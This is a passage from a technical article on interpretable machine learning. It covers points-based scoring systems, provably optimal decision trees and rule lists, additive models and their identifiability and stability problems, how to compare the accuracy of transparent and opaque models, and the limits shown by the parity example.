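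The *optimality gap* is how far the best table found is from the best value still possible. For the mammogram score it was zero, so no permitted table with up to five items fits those records better. It was 3.5% for the telemarketing data and 27.8% for a spam dataset with many continuous inputs, where a much better table could still exist. Every run took less than 20 minutes.

The proof is useful mainly when the result is disappointing. If the best possible five-item table predicts badly, the lender knows that the cause is the limit on items, the permitted points or the inputs, and that more searching won't help. Designers can also add their own conditions, such as a maximum of three age cutoffs, and measure how much each one worsens the predictions.

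FasterRisk, a successor from 2022, omits the proof to run faster. It fits models with few items and decimal weights, tries several scaling factors before rounding, and divides the total by the same factor when converting points to risk. This division removes the distortion described above. FasterRisk also produces many tables of similar quality for the designer to choose from.

RiskSLIM's best-known product is 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures from a first EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and the patient's history. Many seizures in very ill patients cause no visible convulsions, so doctors can detect them only by monitoring the brain continuously. This is laborious, and monitoring one patient for days may keep the equipment from another. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes how a hospital therefore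 added the score and a recommended monitoring time to its EEG reports.

A short table is also easy to reuse for purposes its designers didn't intend. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied 2HELPS2B to 670 routine recordings, which is close to its original use. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* instead relates the score to whether patients woke up and whether they died in hospital, and cautions that this use needs careful validation. RiskSLIM chose the points to predict seizures, and there's no reason to expect them to be the best for predicting death.

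A scoring system makes most sense when someone has to add up points for a few yes-or-no facts at a bedside or a counter. It fits poorly when risk changes smoothly with a number such as age. In the mammogram score, a patient's odds jump by a factor of 2.7 when she turns 60 and don't change with age after that. A scoring system also fails when the effect of one fact depends on another.

### Small trees and rule lists

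A decision tree can represent that kind of dependence. For example, it might use late payments only if the applicant's oldest account is less than three years old. A *rule list* is a tree with a single long branch. It checks conditions in order and makes the prediction attached to the first one that holds.

To keep trees small, designers charge for every leaf, which is an endpoint where the tree makes a prediction:

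$$\text{objective} = \frac{\text{mistakes}}{n} + \lambda \times (\text{number of leaves}).$$

With 1,000 past applicants and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth having only if it prevents more than ten mistakes. For a rule list, the penalty applies to each rule rather than each leaf.

The standard algorithms, such as CART from the 1980s, build a tree greedily. They pick the question that improves the predictions most at that step, divide the cases, and repeat. This is fast but can miss good trees. Suppose applicants default when exactly one of two facts is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either fact alone doesn't improve the predictions, so a greedy algorithm can pass over both, even though a tree that asks about both is always right.

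There are too many possible trees to check each one. With 50 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are nearly 800 billion ways to fill a tree in which each case goes through three questions, and about $3 \times 10^{25}$ ways if each case goes through four. *Branch and bound* makes the search possible by proving that none of the trees in a large family can be the best, without checking them one by one.

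Suppose the best tree found so far has three leaves and makes 120 mistakes on the 1,000 applicants, so its objective is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The search then considers trees that first split on late payments and predict "will repay" for everyone who has none. If that leaf makes 135 mistakes, those mistakes alone add 0.135 to the objective. The other side of the tree needs at least one leaf, so the tree has at least two leaves and its objective is at least 0.135 + 0.02 = 0.155. Every tree that begins this way is therefore worse than the one already found, and the search can drop them all.

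Other shortcuts follow from the same objective:

- Dividing a leaf that makes eight mistakes can never pay, because it saves at most 0.008 and costs at least 0.01.
- If two applicants have identical inputs and only one defaulted, any tree will get one of them wrong, so the search can count that mistake in advance.
- Asking about late payments and then credit use leads to the same group of people as asking in the opposite order, so the search only has to find the best subtree for that group once.

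Once the search has covered or ruled out every family of trees, the best tree found is provably optimal. The GOSDT algorithm works this way for trees, and CORELS does the same for rule lists. The bound is especially simple for rule lists because the first rule that fits a case decides its prediction. If the rules at the top make 135 mistakes, every list that starts with those rules makes at least 135 mistakes.

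A tree is "optimal" only for a given objective and set of permitted trees, as Demirović (2025) emphasises in *Transparent AI by Design*. One of his examples concerns mutations in human proteins, some of which cause cancer. The researchers who collected the data had tried trees built with CART and found them unsatisfactory. Demirović's group searched all small trees for the one with the highest F1-score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best tree had only three questions and scored about 93%, roughly as high as the large ensemble of trees the researchers had used instead. The earlier trees had therefore failed because of the algorithm, and nobody could have known this without a better search.

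Demirović reports that datasets that took hours a few years ago now take seconds. An optimal tree with four levels and seven questions can take longer to find than one with fifteen questions, because the search must also cover the possible placements of the seven.

A 2025 method called SPLIT reduces the running time much further by searching thoroughly only near the top of the tree and finishing the lower branches greedily. Each level greatly multiplies the number of possible trees, so choosing the last few levels greedily makes the search orders of magnitude faster, with little loss in accuracy. However, SPLIT doesn't prove that no better tree exists. A designer who needs that proof still has to run the full search, but one who only needs a good small tree probably doesn't.

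Optimal trees still have several weaknesses. Most of the algorithms need yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to choose cutoffs for every numeric variable before the search begins, and the tree is optimal only for those cutoffs, though Demirović mentions recent methods without this restriction. A much larger greedy tree may predict better than the best small one. A small change in the data can also produce a very different tree, often because many trees are almost equally good. Demirović replies that other models may be just as fragile, and that one can at least see where a tree is fragile. The lender can do that with any one tree, but still won't know from this which of several good trees to believe.

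Rule lists can also mislead people who read them one line at a time, because each rule after the first applies only to the cases that earlier rules missed. Suppose the third line is "otherwise, if more than 70% of the limit is in use, predict repayment". This sounds absurd on its own, but the first two rules may already have caught every applicant with a late payment.

Trees have a similar problem with inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, gave trees four stars out of four for explaining a single case but two and a half for explaining the model's overall behaviour. The ratings are informal but seem about right. One applicant's path down a tree is easy to follow, but the general effect of credit use is harder to describe because the tree may test it in several branches, with a different cutoff and consequence in each.

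### Additive models

An additive model puts everything it has learned about an input's separate effect in one place. Its general form is

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, such as the probability of default, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a *main effect*, a function of one input that a person can plot as a curve. Each $f_{jk}$ is a *pairwise interaction*, which a person can plot as a heat map. Most models use only some of the possible pairs.

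The function $g$ is a fixed conversion called the *link*. For probabilities it is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the effect of a contribution read off a curve depends on the starting risk. A contribution of 0.5 raises a risk of 5% to 8%, but a risk of 50% to 62%.

In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) call models of this form *functionally transparent*. They argue that Lipton's decomposability isn't enough for insurers, who have to know exactly how much each input contributes to a price. The form only uses functions of one or two inputs because people can't easily visualise a function of three.

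If every $f_j$ is a straight line, this is an ordinary regression. The most widely used flexible version is the *Explainable Boosting Machine*, or EBM, which builds its curves out of thousands of tiny trees:

1. Start by predicting the same average risk for every applicant.
2. Measure how far the predictions are from the outcomes. Fit a tiny tree to these errors that may ask only about late payments, and add a small fraction of it, such as 1%, to the late-payment curve.
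3. Measure the errors again, and do the same with a tree that may ask only about credit use. Then do it for account age.
4. Go back to late payments and repeat the cycle, typically for thousands of rounds.
5. Once the curves are finished, freeze them, look for the pairs of inputs that would explain most of the remaining errors, and build their heat maps in the same way.

All the tiny trees that use late payments add up to a single step-shaped curve, so a reader can look at the curve instead of the trees. The algorithm also repeats the procedure on random samples of the data and averages the results, which removes some of the noise.

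Taking turns matters when two inputs carry much of the same information. An algorithm that always picked the most helpful input might give the entire effect to one of them because of a small chance difference in the data. Cycling through the inputs in small steps divides the effect between them. This is usually fairer, though it doesn't determine the right division.

The best-known case for plotting the curves comes from a 2015 paper in which Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of pneumonia patients' risk of dying. The hospital wanted to know which patients it could safely treat at home. In the fitted model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors knew that this was medically backwards and that it happened because patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients.

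The model had therefore learned a pattern that was true of the data but would have been dangerous to use. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their "low risk" would have taken away the treatment that produced the low risk. Accuracy on held-out patients could not have exposed the fault, since those patients had received the same care. But because the effect of asthma was a separate term, someone could see the problem and correct or remove the term.

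It took a doctor to recognise the problem, and other terms may have faults that no one notices. Removing a term also works only if no other input provides the same information. If the data had included inhaler prescriptions, for example, a model refitted without asthma could have learned the same pattern from those.

### Same function, different curves

Although the curves of an additive model show exactly what it computes, they are not always the only curves that do so. Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 if an applicant has a late payment and 0 otherwise, that $x_2$ is 1 if they use most of their credit limit, and that the model adds one unit of risk only when both are true. We can write this as a pure interaction, $x_1x_2$, with no main effects at all. But it is also true that

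$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

The two sides are equal for all four kinds of applicant, but their plots differ. The plot of the left side shows that a late payment has no effect by itself, while the plot of the right side shows that it raises the risk by half a unit, with a correction that depends on credit use. If the two facts about applicants are independent and each is true of half of them, the main effects on the right account for two thirds of the variation in the model's output.

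Designers fix this by adopting a convention. *Centring* requires each curve to average zero over the data, with the remainder going into the constant $\beta_0$. This stops people from moving a constant from one curve to another, but an interaction can still contain a main effect. *Purification* prevents that by requiring the heat map to average zero along every row and column. Any nonzero average moves to the main effects.

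In the example, we start with a heat map that is 1 when both facts are true and 0 otherwise. The row for applicants with a late payment contains 0 and 1, which average 1/2, so we move 1/2 to the late-payment curve, which leaves −1/2 and 1/2 in the row. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, so we move those values to the credit-use curve. The heat map is now 1/4 where both facts are true or both are false, and −1/4 where only one is true, so every row and column averages zero. Centring the late-payment curve then moves 1/4 to the constant, which gives the formula above. If the inputs are correlated, we may have to alternate between rows and columns several times.

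GAMI-Net, an additive model built from small neural networks, includes a similar condition in its training. Sudjianto and Zhang call this condition *marginal clarity*, and it is meant to prevent confusion between a main effect and the interactions that involve the same input.

Purification makes the curves unique, but only for a given population, because the averages depend on how common each kind of applicant is. If each fact is true of a proportion $p$ of applicants, independently, then the purified version is

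$$x_1x_2 = p^2 + p(x_1-p) + p(x_2-p) + (x_1-p)(x_2-p).$$

When each fact is true of 90% of applicants, the main effects account for about 95% of the variation. When each is true of only 10%, they account for about 18%. Two lenders with different applicants could therefore use the same formula and convention but publish very different plots. An auditor comparing purified curves should check which population each curve refers to.

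### Inputs that move together

Even with these conventions, the model can still be ambiguous if its inputs are correlated, because the data may not determine how much of an effect belongs to each input. Statisticians call this *concurvity* when a curve of one input can nearly match a combination of curves of other inputs.

Suppose that everyone in the lender's data opened their first account at the age of 20. Let $a$ be the age of the oldest account and $b$ the applicant's own age, so that $b = a + 20$. One model might contain the term $-0.05a$ and ignore the applicant's own age. Another might contain

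$$0.05a - 0.10b + 2.$$

For a 30-year-old with a ten-year account, both expressions equal −0.5, and they agree just as well for everyone else in the data. But an older account lowers the predicted risk in one model and raises it in the other. Centring the curves wouldn't help, because the slopes for account age would still have opposite signs.

The two expressions give different predictions for an applicant who breaks the pattern. For a 55-year-old who opened their first account five years ago, the first gives −0.25 and the second gives −3.25, so the odds of default differ by a factor of 20. Concurvity therefore differs from the rotation of latents, which leaves every possible prediction unchanged. Here, more data on people who opened accounts late in life could show which model is right.

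Real correlations are rarely perfect, so one version usually fits the data slightly better, but the difference may be too small to hold up in a new sample. Designers can add a term to the training objective that penalises correlation between the curves. This often leaves one input with a flat curve, which is easier to read, but a reader may conclude that the applicant's age doesn't matter when account age is standing in for it.

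The simplest precaution is to plot the correlated inputs against each other and mark the regions where the data is thin. A curve's slope means little if no applicant's data could have shown a different slope. Designers can also decide on substantive grounds which of two inputs belongs in the model, and state that decision before fitting it.

### Plots that are too complicated to read

The curves may also be too irregular to be much use. An EBM's heat maps are made of many small steps, so they often have ragged contours and isolated patches of high or low risk. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) complains that people call such models "glass boxes" because every part can be plotted, even if nobody can compare the plots with what experts know.

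Koike's alternative, the *Bivariate Additive Model*, requires each pairwise function to be a single smooth hill or valley. Eight numbers determine each function: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle, and four widths, so it can slope more steeply on one side than the other. The model's output is the sum of these functions and a constant.

A version of the model with three hills estimates each passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the *Titanic*. The first hill raises the score for women in first class, the second lowers it sharply for older passengers in third class, and the third raises it slightly for women who travelled without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the hills contributed 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a score of about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of that score came from the second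 hill, and a historian could judge whether such an effect of age and class makes sense.

The algorithm has to choose the pairs as well as the shapes. At first, each hill's two inputs are weighted mixtures of all the variables in the data. These mixtures would be ambiguous intermediate variables if training stopped there, but the algorithm gradually shifts all the weight in each mixture to a single variable. It then fixes these choices and continues to adjust the hills. Because the result depends on the random starting point, Koike ran the training ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

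On bicycle rental data, 15 hills had a typical error of 66 rentals, compared with 100 for an EBM with only main effects and 49 for an EBM with interactions. Rentals depend strongly on combinations of inputs, so this is a favourable case for the hills. On California house prices, the hills did worse than both EBMs, with an error of 0.589 against 0.550 and 0.462. More hills generally improve the predictions but give the reader more plots to inspect.

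The simpler shapes do not solve the identifiability problem, which Koike leaves for future work along with concurvity. In the *Titanic* model, class and sex each appear in two of the three hills, so no single plot shows the whole effect of either. Purification can't easily help, because after the row and column averages are moved into separate curves, what remains is no longer a hill. The need for ten restarts also suggests that other runs find other sets of hills, some of which may predict almost as well.

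*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) instead simplifies the main effects by replacing each curve with a few yes-or-no flags, such as whether a patient's bilirubin is at least 5.94 mg/dL. In a dataset of patients with a chronic liver disease, 58% of those with this flag had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients. For classification, a numerical input can have at most one flag for high values and one for low values, so the result resembles a scoring system whose points need not be whole numbers. On six datasets, FlagGAM's probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that of an EBM without interactions.

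FlagGAM's predictions also deteriorated less than those of the other models when Zhao and Welsch deleted values or added noise on three datasets. A missing value doesn't trigger a flag. This is easy to explain, but a patient whose bilirubin nobody measured gets the same contribution as one whose bilirubin was normal. If doctors skip the test for a reason, the designer should add a separate flag for "not measured", which the method allows.

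### Whether the curves survive refitting

Refitting the model makes all of these problems more visible. Insurers refit often because their contracts are short and their customers change. If the price curve for older cars bends the other way after a refit, the model's users will reasonably ask which version was right.

Côté and Côté proposed a way to measure such changes. For each curve or heat map, they take the difference between the old and new values for every policyholder, square it, and average the results. They then add up the averages:

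$$\text{MSS} = \sum_{t} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_t^{\text{new}}(x_i) - f_t^{\text{old}}(x_i)\right)^2.$$

Here $t$ runs over all the main effects and interactions, and a term that appears in only one version counts as zero in the other. Since the measure is a sum, an analyst can see which inputs and customers account for the instability. Without centring, a constant that moved from one curve to another would count as a change even though the model was the same, so Côté and Côté centred the numerical inputs of the ordinary regression as well.

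They tested the measure on three public car insurance datasets, each with 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders. For each, they held back a random 30% of the data, fitted the models to part of the rest, and refitted them after adding some of the held-back data. On the dataset they examined most closely, ordinary regression was the most stable, followed by EBMs and then additive models with smooth curves. EBMs predicted better than the other two.

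Much of the instability came from ranges with little data. The smooth curves changed most for very old cars, and the EBM's curves also changed at latitudes where few customers lived. The algorithm had selected most of the EBM's unstable interactions in only one of the two fits.

Large changes in the curves did not always produce large changes in the prices, because a rise in one curve could cancel a fall in another, as one would expect when effects can shift between inputs. An insurer who monitors only the prices may therefore miss a change in the model's explanation for them.

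Because the held-back data was a random sample, nothing about the customers or the roads had changed between the two fits. The study therefore measures how much the curves move from noise alone. A year of new claims could easily move them further, and it would then be harder to separate noise from a real change in risk.

The most effective remedy was to start the new model from the old model's predictions and fit only the remaining errors. This cut the EBM's instability by roughly half or more in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and outcome, and in most cases increased the prediction error by less than 1%. Keeping the old tuning settings also helped in most cases, but keeping the old list of interactions often made little difference.

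If the new model starts from the old predictions, it inherits the old model's mistakes. Had the pneumonia model been refitted this way, the new version would have started out predicting that asthma protects people. So it seems sensible to check the old curves before starting from them, and to occasionally fit a model from scratch and compare the two.

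## Measuring what the simpler model costs in accuracy

A points table, a small tree or an additive model may predict as well as an opaque model, or much worse. The only way to know for a given dataset is to fit both kinds and compare their accuracy. This is not difficult, but taking more care over one model than the other can easily bias the result.

### How to compare the models

1. Decide how much accuracy the transparent model may lose. A margin of one percentage point, for example, allows ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants.
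2. Divide the data into training cases and test cases, and use the same division for every model.
3. Fit the strongest unconstrained model available as a reference. For tables this is often a large set of *boosted trees*, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.
4. Fit transparent models of increasing size, and tune them as carefully as the reference.
5. Subtract the reference's error on the test cases from each model's error, and calculate a 95% interval for the difference.
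6. Choose the simplest model whose whole interval lies below the margin.

Suppose the lender has 4,000 test applicants and has set a margin of one percentage point. (All figures are fictional.)

| Model | Wrong | Only this model wrong | Only the reference wrong | Extra errors (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (reference) | 720 | | | | |
| Points table, 3 items | 840 | 300 | 180 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
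| Points table, 6 items | 748 | 224 | 196 | 0.7 | −0.3 to 1.7 |
| Additive model, curves only | 728 | 104 | 96 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Additive model, curves and five heat maps | 724 | 82 | 78 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.7 |

If only the transparent model is wrong about $b$ of the $n$ applicants, and only the reference model is wrong about $c$ of them, the difference in error rates is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For the additive model with curves only, the difference is 0.2 points and the standard error is 0.35, so the confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either way. If the lender had tested the two models on different applicants, it would extend about 1.7 points either way.

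Under the rule above, the lender should choose the additive model with curves only. The six-item table is simpler, and its estimated accuracy loss of 0.7 points is below the one-point margin, but the true loss could be as high as 1.7 points. If the estimate stayed at 0.7, the lender would need about 45,000 test applicants to show that the loss was below one point. A lender who strongly prefers a table that staff can add up by hand could allow a larger margin, but should decide this before seeing the results.

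The intervals only account for chance in which applicants ended up in the test set. Refitting the models on other splits of the data shows how much the result also depends on the training cases. These splits overlap, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Choosing between several models on one test set also favours whichever did well on it by chance, so it is worth checking the chosen model on applicants not used to choose it.

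A weak transparent model can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost to transparency. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman had graded CART, his own greedy algorithm, rather than trees in general. Underestimating the loss is just as easy, since someone who hopes the transparent model will win has little reason to tune the reference model thoroughly.

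### Why a simple model is often nearly as good

Whether an applicant defaults depends partly on events that aren't in the model's inputs, such as losing a job next year. This randomness, or *noise*, limits how accurate any model can be and makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart.

Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of cases and another on 10%, and we flip each outcome with probability $\rho$. A model with error $e$ now has error $e + \rho(1-2e)$. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the errors become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. In general, flipping multiplies the gap by $1-2\rho$.

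The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}$ is the training error, $\hat{f}$ is the model that minimizes it, and $\theta$ is the margin. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the 5% model above is the best in its class and the margin is four points, the 10% model is outside the set before the flipping and inside it afterwards.

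Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, the variance is $e(1-e)$. For the 5% model it rises from 0.048 to 0.177 after the flipping.
2. When losses vary more, training results are a worse guide to new cases. The researchers derive an upper bound on how far the true error of a good model can exceed its training error. The main term of the bound is $\sqrt{(2\sigma^2/n)\log(|R|/\delta)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among the good models, $n$ the number of training cases, $|R|$ the number of good models and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails.
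3. The analyst notices the gap on validation data and switches to a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are good. This fraction, the *Rashomon ratio*, falls as a class becomes more complex because there are many more ways to extend a good tree badly than well. The researchers found such a fall across 19 datasets, using trees with one to seven levels and linear models with one to four inputs.

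According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set, meaning a large set of good models, can guarantee that a simpler accurate model exists. For example, if the set contains a complicated curve and every curve close to it, then it also contains any nearby curve with fewer bends. The argument holds only if the set contains such neighbourhoods and the simpler class approximates the complex one well.

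Semenova and colleagues also tested the link between noise and the size of the set by flipping up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counting all the good trees with up to four levels. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. Datasets that were hard to predict from the start, including FICO's loan data, had more good trees than clean datasets did.

From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and cable records, some dating from the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

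### What the noise argument does not guarantee

Some of these steps are weaker than others. A higher upper bound on the gap between training and true error doesn't prove that the gap itself is larger. The proof that smaller trees have a higher Rashomon ratio covers only complete trees. It also assumes that every leaf of every good tree is right clearly more often than wrong, and that some inputs are useless without the others. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that most real tables seem to have many good models, but one can easily construct data with very few.

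The Rashomon set is also defined relative to the best model *in its class*. If even the best three-item table predicts badly, a large Rashomon set of three-item tables only means that the lender has many bad tables to choose from, so the lender still needs an unconstrained model for comparison.

The source of the noise also matters. If applicants' fortunes really are random, the simple model's small disadvantage on the test cases is all the accuracy the lender will lose by using it. But if clerks recorded a fifth of the outcomes wrongly, the models with test error rates of 23% and 26% are actually wrong for about 5% and 10% of applicants, so the test shows a gap of 3 percentage points when the true gap is about 5. Better inputs can also change the comparison. A lender who starts to collect bank transactions may find that defaults have become more predictable and that the simple model has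 fallen behind.

Two models with nearly equal error can make different predictions for the same person. In the fictional table, the reference model and the additive model with curves only differ by eight errors, but they disagree about 200 applicants, or one in twenty.

### How additive models do on many datasets

The largest recent comparison supports the view that additive models lose little accuracy on most tabular datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model called CoGA²M on TALENT, a collection of 300 such datasets with published results for about 30 other methods. The model uses smooth functions of one or two inputs, each a blend of coarse and fine curves. The researchers did not tune its settings for each dataset.

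CoGA²M ranked 7th of 32 both on tasks with two classes and on tasks with more than two. On tasks with a numerical output, it ranked 11th of 29, slightly outside the "top third" that the researchers claim. Ranks don't show how much the methods differ in accuracy, but for 22 of the numerical datasets the paper lists $R^2$ for both CoGA²M and LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. CoGA²M had the higher $R^2$ on 15 of the 22 datasets, and on six of the other seven, its $R^2$ was lower by no more than 0.031.

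The exception was the kin8nm dataset, where the simpler model scored 0.611 against 0.824. The data come from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, and the position of the hand depends on all the joint angles together. A designer who looked only at average ranks would not learn that the simpler model can lose this much accuracy on some problems.

CoGA²M reaches this accuracy with a separate function for each input and each pair of inputs, so a table with 20 inputs has 20 curves and 190 heat maps. The model passes the strict reading of full transparency, but few people would go through every plot. A designer who keeps only five heat maps should measure the accuracy of that smaller model.

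In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026) searched the literature up to November 2024 and found 143 papers that had tested both generalised additive models and neural networks, on a total of 430 real tabular datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the most common performance measures. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time.

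The review is limited partly by the papers it covers, many of which left out basic facts about their data or networks. If a paper tried several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues used the best one, which favors whichever side of the comparison had more versions. Most of the networks were ordinary layered ones, which are no longer the strongest models to compare against on tabular data.

Additive models look somewhat worse when compared with stronger models. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, observe that additive models built from neural networks beat older additive models but often do worse than boosted trees and *transformers*, the type of network behind language models. They describe *prior-fitted* transformers as the best performers, though limited to smaller datasets. These tabular foundation models are trained in advance on many datasets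 so that they can make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. A designer with a small table should therefore try one as the reference, since beating an ordinary neural network may no longer mean much.

Thielmann and colleagues' own solution combines a set of one-input curves with a transformer that takes all the inputs. They report that the combination is as accurate as opaque models while its curves stay readable. But the transformer's contribution is an ambiguous intermediate variable, and a curve for account age no longer gives the whole effect of account age. The model therefore doesn't meet either reading of full transparency.

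### When new cases differ from the training data

A test set drawn at random contains the same kinds of cases as the training data. Lenders also get applicants unlike any they have seen, and an additive model might handle these better because it learns the effect of each input separately and can then add the effects together.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by cutting a connected region out of the middle of a dataset and using the cases inside it as the test set. A search algorithm positioned the region to make these cases as hard as possible to predict from the rest. They then measured how much $R^2$ fell compared with an ordinary test set. On average across 22 datasets, $R^2$ fell by 0.247 less for CoGA²M than for LightGBM (95% interval 0.048 to 0.488), and CoGA²M had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22.

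The average exaggerates CoGA²M's advantage over LightGBM. The median advantage was about 0.12, and the largest came from a dataset of laptop prices, where CoGA²M scored −0.012 and LightGBM scored −2.356. Both models failed on this dataset, and it should have been excluded under the paper's own rule. Without it, the average advantage is 0.158.

The researchers excluded other datasets on which both models scored below zero. On two of these, which record computer activity, CoGA²M scored −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored between −5 and −6. A smooth curve can continue sensibly into a region without data, but it can also reach absurd values there. Boosted trees can't easily do this, because they predict by combining constants fitted to the training data. So an additive model probably has an advantage on moderately unfamiliar cases, but the lender should limit the model's predictions to a plausible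 range.

### Where a model without intermediate variables must lose

More data and better fitting don't help if the model's form can't represent the pattern. The standard example is *parity*, meaning whether an odd number of $n$ yes-or-no facts are true.

Knowing all but one of the facts is no help, because the last one decides the answer. Suppose all combinations are equally common and an additive model uses functions of at most $k$ inputs, with $k$ smaller than $n$. Write each fact $x_i$ as +1 or −1, so that parity is the product of all of them. For any function $h$ that leaves out $x_n$,

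$$E[h \cdot x_1x_2\cdots x_n] = E[h \cdot x_1\cdots x_{n-1}]\;E[x_n] = 0.$$

The same is true whichever fact $h$ leaves out, so no sum of such functions correlates with parity. The best such model therefore has only flat curves and heat maps, and it predicts 50% for everyone.

(Adding a cutoff to the score can still beat a coin toss. With five facts, "odd if at least three are true" is right for 22 of the 32 combinations. This advantage shrinks as $n$ grows, and the usual training objectives would not find the rule anyway.)

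A flat list of and-rules can represent parity exactly, but only by listing every odd combination of facts. A rule that left out a fact would also cover an even combination. Each rule must therefore mention all $n$ facts and covers only one combination, so the list needs $2^{n-1}$ rules, or 16 for five facts and 524,288 for twenty.

With intermediate variables, the problem becomes easy. Let $\oplus$ mean "exactly one of the two is true", and calculate

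$$p_2 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad p_3 = p_2 \oplus x_3, \qquad \ldots, \qquad p_n = p_{n-1} \oplus x_n.$$

This takes $n-1$ steps, or 19 for twenty facts. *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2020) points out that each step needs two and-rules, so five facts take 8 rules instead of 16. Each intermediate variable also has an exact meaning. For example, $p_3$ is true if an odd number of the first three facts are true. A learned chain of this kind satisfies the permissive reading but not the strict one.

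A designer who suspects parity can count the true facts and check whether the total is odd, a fixed rule applied to a sum, instead of using the chain. It often makes sense to look for another simple form before adding intermediate variables. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (2023) uses the example "at least three of these five facts are true", which needs a deep tree or a standard logical formula with 13 clauses. A points table can express it with one point per fact and a cutoff of three.

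### Whether layered rules are easier to learn

Parity shows that layers can make a model much shorter, but an algorithm still has to find useful ones. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) tested whether a simple algorithm could do this in networks made of "and" and "or" steps. The flat network had one hidden layer of 20 rules, and the deep ones had three or five hidden layers. The same algorithm trained all of them by switching connections on or off and keeping the changes that helped most.

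The accuracy test used 20 artificial datasets, generated from random layered rules over ten yes-or-no inputs. Each pattern was checked to make sure that 20 flat rules could also express it. Average accuracy was 93.9% for the flat network, 95.0% for the network with three hidden layers and 94.7% for the one with five. At least one of the two deeper networks was more accurate than the flat one on 16 of the 20 datasets.

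But two established learners without hidden layers did better than all three networks. The rule learner Ripper averaged 95.9% and CART 96.4%. So layers improved accuracy when the training algorithm was the same, but a better algorithm improved it more. Beck and Fürnkranz said they had not set out to beat these learners.

They left parity out of the experiment because their greedy algorithm, like the greedy tree algorithms in the previous section, would have skipped steps that don't help by themselves. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the same obstacle more generally. The training data label the output but not the intermediate concepts, so a rule learner has no direct measure of whether a concept is useful. An earlier attempt trained each layer to predict the final answer, which prevented it from discovering complex concepts.

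The deep networks did better on four of the six real datasets, and the flat network did better on the other two. One of those two was a chess endgame. Experts had designed its inputs over several rounds so that a decision tree could learn the game, which means people had worked out the intermediate concepts before training began.

Methods for finding flat rules have also improved since then. In *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026) choose all the rules in a set together, minimising mistakes plus a penalty for every condition. They report accuracy as good as or better than well-known rule and tree learners. It is therefore sensible to try a well-optimised flat model before concluding that a problem needs layers.

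Shorter rules may not be easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) suggests that layered rules help readers only if the intermediate concepts mean something to them. It describes a study in which people were encouraged to think of meaningful names for such concepts, but the results did not confirm that this made the rules easier to understand.

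### Images and text

Patterns as awkward as parity seem to be rare in tables of meaningful facts but are very common in raw images. For example, an edge between a light and a dark area occurs where exactly one of two neighbouring pixels is bright, which is parity with two inputs.

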